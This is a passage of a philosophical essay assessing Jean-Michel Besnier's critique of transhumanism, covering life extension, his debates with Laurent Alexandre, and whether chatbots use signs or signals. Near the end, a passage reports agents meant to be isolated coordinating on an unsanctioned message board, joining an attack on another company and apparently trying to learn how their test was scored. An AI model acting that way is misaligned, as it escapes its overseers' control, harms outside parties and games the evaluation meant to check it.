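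Ageing is the case that matters most for the argument with Kurzweil, and Besnier's test classifies its treatment as both repair and enhancement. Giving a seventy-year-old the heart and joints she had at thirty would be repair, because it would restore capacities she once had. But ageing is normal for the species, so a treatment that stopped it would take her outside the species' norms, which makes it enhancement. If Besnier calls it enhancement, he has to explain why medicine may treat a failing hip, which is also a normal part of ageing, but may not stop ageing as a whole.

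Besnier is aware that the line between medical treatment and enhancement is getting harder to maintain. He says that doctors now speak of repairing patients rather than treating them, and that people increasingly want to use the repair of a defect as an opportunity for enhancement. This may well happen, and it would be a reason for rules about particular treatments, but it doesn't show that enhancement is wrong.

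### Arguing from motives

Besnier's diagnosis that transhumanists are tired of being human might explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it can't show that they are mistaken. Even if every transhumanist were tired of being human, ageing could still be bad and a cure for it could still be good.

The diagnosis may also be wrong about many of them. Wanting to live longer is at least as natural in someone who loves life as in someone who is weary of it. A woman who enjoys her work, her friends and her garden can want another fifty years of them without being ashamed of anything. Claude Habib, who shares many of Besnier's worries, said after the lecture that the promise was hard to refuse, since nobody wants to suffer, grow old or be ill.

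Besnier recalls hearing his opponent Alexandre tell someone who didn't want to be immortal that this proved they were depressive, and he asks what one can do with such arguments. His complaint is fair, but he argues the same way when he traces the wish to escape human limits to a general depression. He is more polite than Alexandre, since he diagnoses a culture rather than the person in front of him, but he too leaves the other side's reasons unanswered.

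Le Dévédec's *« Sans limites »* (2021) quotes the French transhumanist Marc Roux, who wants to free people from the "terror management" that the prospect of death imposes on them. On this view, people call death normal and good because they can't bear to think otherwise. Even if that is true of many people, it doesn't show whether death is good.

### Whether a much longer life would be good

A stronger defence of life extension does not depend on anyone's state of mind. In his 1970 essay "Death", the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that more life would have contained. The fact that everyone dies does not make death less bad, just as six months of agony before death would be no less bad if everyone were certain to suffer it. The argument applies at ninety as well as at thirty, as long as living longer would bring more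 good things.

Roux's goal of "amortality" fits this argument. He means a life free of most disease and ageing that could last several centuries and has no fixed end, which is different from immortality. Comte-Sponville made the same point in a debate with Alexandre, who wrote *La mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death"). He said that however far medicine advances, he would still die if someone shot him in the head. Alexandre replied that the only way to be truly immortal was to dematerialise, by turning the mind into digital files and storing them in the cloud.

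The best-known defence of mortality is "The Makropulos Case" (1973) by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. It discusses the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who is 342 years old because an elixir has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything that could matter to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. In the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argued that anyone who lived forever with the same character would run out of things to want. He also argued that if their character changed completely, it would be unclear why they should care now about surviving as that later person.

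Besnier comes close to the first half of this argument. He finds in Michel Houellebecq's novels a world without chance, birth or death, where people live in an eternal present and risk boredom. He also cites the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who thought people at the end of history would return to a kind of animal life, consuming without the desire that had made them historical beings.

Kurzweil expects people's minds to grow enormously, so the second half of the dilemma is a bigger problem for him than boredom. He could answer that people already change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, and few regret having grown up.

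Williams's argument gives little reason to die at eighty-five rather than at two hundred, even if he is right about eternity. People who live as long as they want can stop when they are bored, as his heroine did. A person who doesn't age is still finite, since an accident, a murder or a new disease can kill them. Besnier's defence of finitude is therefore much stronger against uploading than against a cure for ageing, though he treats the two as parts of one project.

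### Le Dévédec's political explanation

Nicolas Le Dévédec, who teaches at HEC Montréal, is as hostile to transhumanism as Besnier but explains the weariness differently. He rejects the complaint that transhumanists corrupt human nature, because he thinks it takes the politics out of the debate. In his view, people are exhausted because capitalist societies tell them to optimise their bodies, sleep, moods and performance without end, and they burn out when these demands exceed the limits of a living body.

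Besnier follows the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis in distinguishing the modern ideal of autonomy, in which people make their own rules individually and together, from that of mastery, or unlimited control over nature. He argues that transhumanists pursue mastery and call it freedom, but only shift the limits they claim to remove. Someone who escapes a bodily limit with a device comes to depend on the companies and technical systems behind it, over which they have little political influence.

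Ehrenberg's thesis fits Le Dévédec's explanation better than Besnier's. Employers and governments can impose or relax a norm of personal initiative, and the norm can wear people out whether or not they envy machines. If Besnier is right, people should feel diminished wherever machines outclass them, even in easy jobs. If Le Dévédec is right, a slower pace and more say over their work should help them, however good the machines become. Both rely mainly on other theorists, so neither has the evidence to show which explanation is right.

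Le Dévédec still faces the question of finitude. He denies that there is a fixed human nature, yet he relies on people's limits as living beings, and a transhumanist will answer that those are exactly the limits to raise. His best reply is that demands would rise with the limits. If a pill let everyone work sixteen hours a day, employers could soon expect them to do so.

That reply works for stamina and concentration, where people compete, but much less well for death. The man in the Californian hospital was not competing with anyone, and he would not have lived another year in a fairer economy.

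## The debate with Laurent Alexandre and the interviews on intelligent machines

Besnier has debated these questions many times with Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and entrepreneur who wants medicine to go as far as technology allows. *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* ("Do Robots Make Love?") (Alexandre and Besnier, 2016) presents their debate as a dialogue on twelve questions. They write in the prologue that they still disagree fundamentally. But both value reasoned argument and think that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, because everything depends on how people choose to use it.

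### Whether to improve the species

Alexandre begins with blindness. Age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina, already affected more than a million people in France, and he expected one in three to develop it. The electronic implants of the time gave patients only poor sight, but he thought better chips and sensors would make them useful. He asks why anyone should go without them, and Besnier agrees that nobody should.

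Besnier and Alexandre disagree about what comes next. Alexandre says that obviously no one in 2080 will imprison blind people for wanting an artificial retina that gives better sight than a normal eye. He therefore predicts that medicine will move within a few decades from repairing people to augmenting them, and adds that a vaccinated person is already augmented. The vaccine example is hard to reconcile with the line between repair and enhancement that Besnier later defended, since a vaccine doesn't restore anything the patient has lost.

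The prison question is a weaker argument. It would be cruel to punish blind people for seeing too well, but a state could still refuse to license the same retina for people with healthy eyes. Alexandre also predicts that we will go further because we will be able to, but that prediction gives no reason to think we should. Besnier compares this attitude to the physicist Dennis Gabor's maxim that whatever is technically feasible deserves to be made, regardless of the ethical consequences. He says ethics committees struggle against it because political and industrial leaders treat it as dogma that innovation must go ahead whatever the consequences.

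Although Besnier defends finitude, he then concedes that the only definition of the human he finds incontestable is Rousseau's, that humans are perfectible. On this view, people are born unfinished and have to go on improving themselves, while an animal is at birth what it will be when it dies. This is close to Kurzweil's definition of humans, and it makes enhancement as such much harder to oppose.

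Besnier could reconcile the two views by saying that people improve themselves only because they are unfinished, so a perfect being would no longer be human. He seems to mean something like this when he describes Kurzweil's posthuman as a creature that would rid us of ourselves and of our "trop modeste perfectibilité" (too modest perfectibility). But Kurzweil expects intelligence to keep growing, which sounds more like endless perfectibility than the promise of a finished being.

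Alexandre replies that Rousseau is out of date because animals can improve too. He cites experiments in which scientists made mice cleverer by giving them human brain cells or segments of human DNA. His reply misses Rousseau's point, because the mice did nothing to improve themselves.

Besnier also compares Kurzweil to the French biologist Jean Rostand, who in 1962 called the transformation of man the boldest gamble in human history and thought it might be closer than people supposed. Besnier says that Rostand and Kurzweil have the same confidence in technology, but that Rostand always cared about sharing the benefits of research, while Kurzweil embraces an almost aggressive individualism. In Besnier's view, Rostand combined his eugenics with a concern for truth and coherence, whereas Kurzweil, in his own eugenics, cares only about efficiency and rupture.

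The comparison shows that Besnier can tolerate even a project to transform humans if its author has the right concerns. It is rather unfair to Kurzweil. Besnier quotes nothing to support the charge of individualism, and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on technology becoming steadily cheaper, which would spread the benefits even if nobody set out to share them. Besnier is also oddly gentle with Rostand, since he has just warned that "improving the species" is another name for eugenics. Alexandre sounds more troubled by eugenics than one might expect. He says he regrets that France is already sliding into it, since 97 percent of Down's syndrome pregnancies there end in termination.

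### Language, politics and IQ

Besnier accepts that technology helped make us human but insists that language did too. He draws on the myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Prometheus gives humans fire and technical skill. With these alone they would have destroyed one another, so Zeus sends Hermes to give them the art of politics. Besnier identifies this art with language, which people use to argue, deliberate and decide what to do with their techniques. He told DirectIndustry e-magazine in 2019 that technology is catastrophic without language, and that language alone leads to stagnation.

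In Plato's dialogue, however, people have already learned to speak before Hermes arrives. He brings them respect and justice, because speech had not been enough to stop them wronging each other. This correction doesn't undermine Besnier's conclusion and may even make it easier to defend, since the need for politics then doesn't depend on whether only humans can use language.

Alexandre responds by warning about rivalry between countries. He says that only 13 percent of French people approve of raising children's IQ by intervening on the foetus, compared with 39 percent of Chinese people and half of young Chinese people. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that selecting embryos could raise a country's average IQ by 60 points within a few decades, and concludes that countries practising eugenics would soon be the masters.

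Besnier says that this fetishism of IQ belongs to another age and relies on a very narrow idea of intelligence. He wants the species to improve, but he doesn't mean that individuals should perform better. This is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it doesn't answer Alexandre. If high IQ scores brought wealth and weapons, a country that refused to pursue them would be at a disadvantage, even if the scores measured only a narrow kind of intelligence. The weakness in Alexandre's argument is that embryo selection is too slow. A child from an embryo selected in 2016 would be about ten years old today, and machines have improved far more in those ten years than selection could have improved people.

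### How people come to resemble machines

Besnier thinks people are already merging with machines in a cruder way than Kurzweil imagines, by simplifying themselves until they fit the machines. He explained this in a January 2017 interview with the French magazine *La Vie* (Labroux-Satabin, 2017). People can choose whether to use a tool, he said, but artificial intelligence is spreading everywhere and taking that choice away. His example is again the telephone menu with its star key. Callers can't explain, hesitate or joke. They can only obey an abstract instruction, and so have to behave like machines.

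Besnier traces this to a change in what people mean by intelligence. In Descartes's time, it meant a mind's stock of ideas and knowledge. Artificial intelligence, he says, redefined it as a set of operations, and people now apply that definition to themselves. He prefers the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that there are several intelligences, including musical and verbal ones.

Language models have made the example partly outdated, because a caller can now describe a problem in ordinary sentences and the machine adapts to the caller. Besnier's point about choice holds up better, because a person who wants to talk to a human being and can't reach one has lost something, however fluent the machine is.

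In the 2019 interview, Besnier added the idea of "functional stupidity", which he takes from sociologists of business. They found that companies of all sizes encourage employees to react quickly rather than think or use what they know. Besnier was surprised at how well this describes finance, where firms ask graduates of the best schools to be responsive rather than inventive. But this is mostly evidence about managers, who can demand thoughtless speed from people working with paper and telephones, or give people with powerful software time to think. Besnier is careless about causes when he says in the same interview that robot traders caused the 2008 financial crisis, since bad mortgage lending had much more to do with it.

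He made the argument again in May 2024, in an article for the newspaper *La Croix* with a mathematician and a journalist. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne argue that we should worry less about machines taking control than about becoming machines ourselves by dealing with them. They think that talking to digital interfaces impoverishes our language, and that algorithms built on statistical regularities make people more alike. Their most concrete evidence is the claim that London taxi drivers who use a map have a larger hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, than those who use GPS. None of the three studies they cite made that comparison among taxi drivers, though one did compare GPS with maps. The claim that machines are simplifying us is therefore plausible, but Besnier has not shown how large the effect is.

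Besnier has since returned to the theme in a book, *N'être plus qu'un objet* ("To Be No More Than an Object") (Besnier, 2025). In its description of the book, the publisher recalls that philosophers have rightly condemned treating people as objects, then turns to recent technology.

### Signs, signals and ChatGPT

After his 2023 lecture, Besnier applied a distinction between signs and signals to ChatGPT. A sign invites another sign in reply and so opens a dialogue, whereas a signal triggers a behaviour, as when a red light makes drivers stop without negotiation. Besnier said that chatbots only appear to use signs. ChatGPT has stored many words and sentences, and it calculates which word is likely to follow which. Each word acts on the machine as a signal, and it responds by adding another, which gives people the impression of meaning.

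André Comte-Sponville had raised the difficulty before Besnier gave this explanation. He had asked ChatGPT to write a magazine article for him and found the result flat but not stupid. It also wrote a passable love poem for his wife. He assumed there was no consciousness behind the words, and it troubled him that the program did the job anyway.

One problem with Besnier's account is that he defines a sign by what it invites but judges ChatGPT by how it works inside. Its answers plainly invite replies, and people reply to them all day. The mechanism doesn't settle the matter either, since a human brain also works by cells that trigger one another, and nobody concludes that humans exchange only signals. The French philosopher Thibaut Giraud takes nearly the opposite view of language models. According to La Vie des idées (2026), his book *La Parole aux machines* opens with the thesis that humans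 have lost their monopoly on language.

Besnier said that ChatGPT might be a way to test his distinction, and AI has since made the test much harder. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about objects in number theory called class groups. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reported that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. A text that merely gave an impression of meaning would have failed that check. Language models do learn by predicting words, but we can no longer infer from this what they can't do.

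Agents also write to each other. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had used an unsanctioned message board during a security test, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. Messages that draw replies and lead to a joint plan are signs by Besnier's definition, whatever produces them.

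These results overturn the limits that Besnier's account seemed to set on what machines can do. They don't settle whether a machine has an inner life, because a proof is correct whether or not anyone experienced anything while producing it. The agents that proved the theorem showed a good deal of understanding if that means being able to use ideas correctly in new situations, but if understanding requires experience, the proof is no evidence either way.

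Another of Besnier's ideas about intelligence holds up better. In the same discussion, he said that being intelligent means resisting one's automatisms, and that humans can do useless things, such as poetry. Comte-Sponville's love poem is a poor counterexample because the program wrote it on request. The agents in the OpenAI incident did depart from their instructions, but METR found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. This is a strong example of the obsession with efficiency that Besnier dislikes.

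### Machines that build machines

Michel Hannoun, who had pressed Besnier on repair and enhancement in 2023, also asked who would make the parts for augmented people. Besnier took him to be suggesting that engineers would always be in charge, and he wasn't sure they would. He had worked with researchers at the French defence procurement agency, and he recalled that seven or eight years earlier everyone had thought of a drone as a machine controlled by a soldier. He said some drones now acted on their own initiative, and concluded that machines able to make machines were "pas complètement invraisemblable" (not completely implausible).

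That cautious remark has held up better than his account of ChatGPT. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a clear step towards I. J. Good's machine that designs its own successor, although people still direct the research. It also challenges Rousseau's definition more seriously than Alexandre's mice do, because the AI is contributing to its own improvement.

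The anthropologist and AI researcher Paul Jorion thinks the singularity has already happened. Interviewed by Ribot (2024) in *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent than we are*, he dates it to March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. He defines it as the point at which people lose control of technological development because something more intelligent can make the decisions. By that definition his date looks too early. People lost control of some agents in the OpenAI incident, but more than three years after GPT-4 they still decide which models to train and release. Jorion agrees with Besnier that the new machines depress us, but he is far more hopeful, and says that when GPT-4 appeared he thought the cavalry had arrived.

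### Whether anyone can stop it

According to Besnier, Alexandre presents the future as a train that people must board, and his "chimpanzees of the future" are those who stay on the platform. The image mixes a prediction with a threat. It shows that each person has a reason to board if the others are boarding, but not that the train will leave whatever people do. If everyone believes the prediction, they may well make it come true.

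Besnier objects to this fatalism, but in 2019 he came close to sharing it. When the interviewer asked why we keep moving towards AI, he answered that technologies have a logic of their own, which makes everything feasible happen whatever the consequences. Even if we all declared AI harmful, he said, innovations would still converge to improve it. In 2016 he had criticised people for believing that everything feasible deserves to be made.

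Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe. Innovations don't converge without engineers and investors, who would also condemn AI if everyone did. Carnegie Council reports a similar objection from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who says that technology doesn't simply happen to us but reflects deliberate human choices. A weaker version is much more plausible. Many people could think AI is dangerous and still build it because each company or country expects its rivals to continue.

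Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed laws that would deal with this weaker version. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law that binds every leading company removes part of each company's excuse that its competitors won't stop, at least within one country. But Amodei opposes a general pause, so even if legislators adopted the whole plan, AI would go on improving, as Besnier said it would. Legislators would also have to act quickly, because at the doubled pace that METR estimated, AI would make as much progress on such tasks in the three years it might take to pass a law as it used to make in six.

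Besnier's 2019 claim undercuts his call for resistance if he means it literally. His paper on birth from the same year called for resistance to what others present as inevitable, but in the interview he presents something as inevitable himself. Someone can resist without hope, as a matter of honour, but Besnier asks for more than that. Elsewhere in the interview he blames large technology companies for taking away democratic initiative, and says politicians are "eating out of their hands". This cause is political, and voters and governments can do something about it.

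His later work fits this political reading. In December 2024 he and Alexandre were guests on LCP's *L'homme machine* (2024), a French parliamentary television programme about merging humans and machines. In the *La Croix* article earlier that year, Besnier and colleagues had called for a political debate about AI. They complained that the European Union's AI regulation requires no check before companies deploy systems that affect people's access to health care, jobs or credit, which implies that they think laws can make a difference.

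The article also departs from what Besnier agreed with Alexandre in 2016. He and his co-authors now count the belief that technology is neutral among society's mistakes. If they are right, choosing good uses for whatever engineers produce isn't enough, and people will sometimes have to prevent a technology from being built. That is much harder politically, and the three authors don't say who would have the power to do it.
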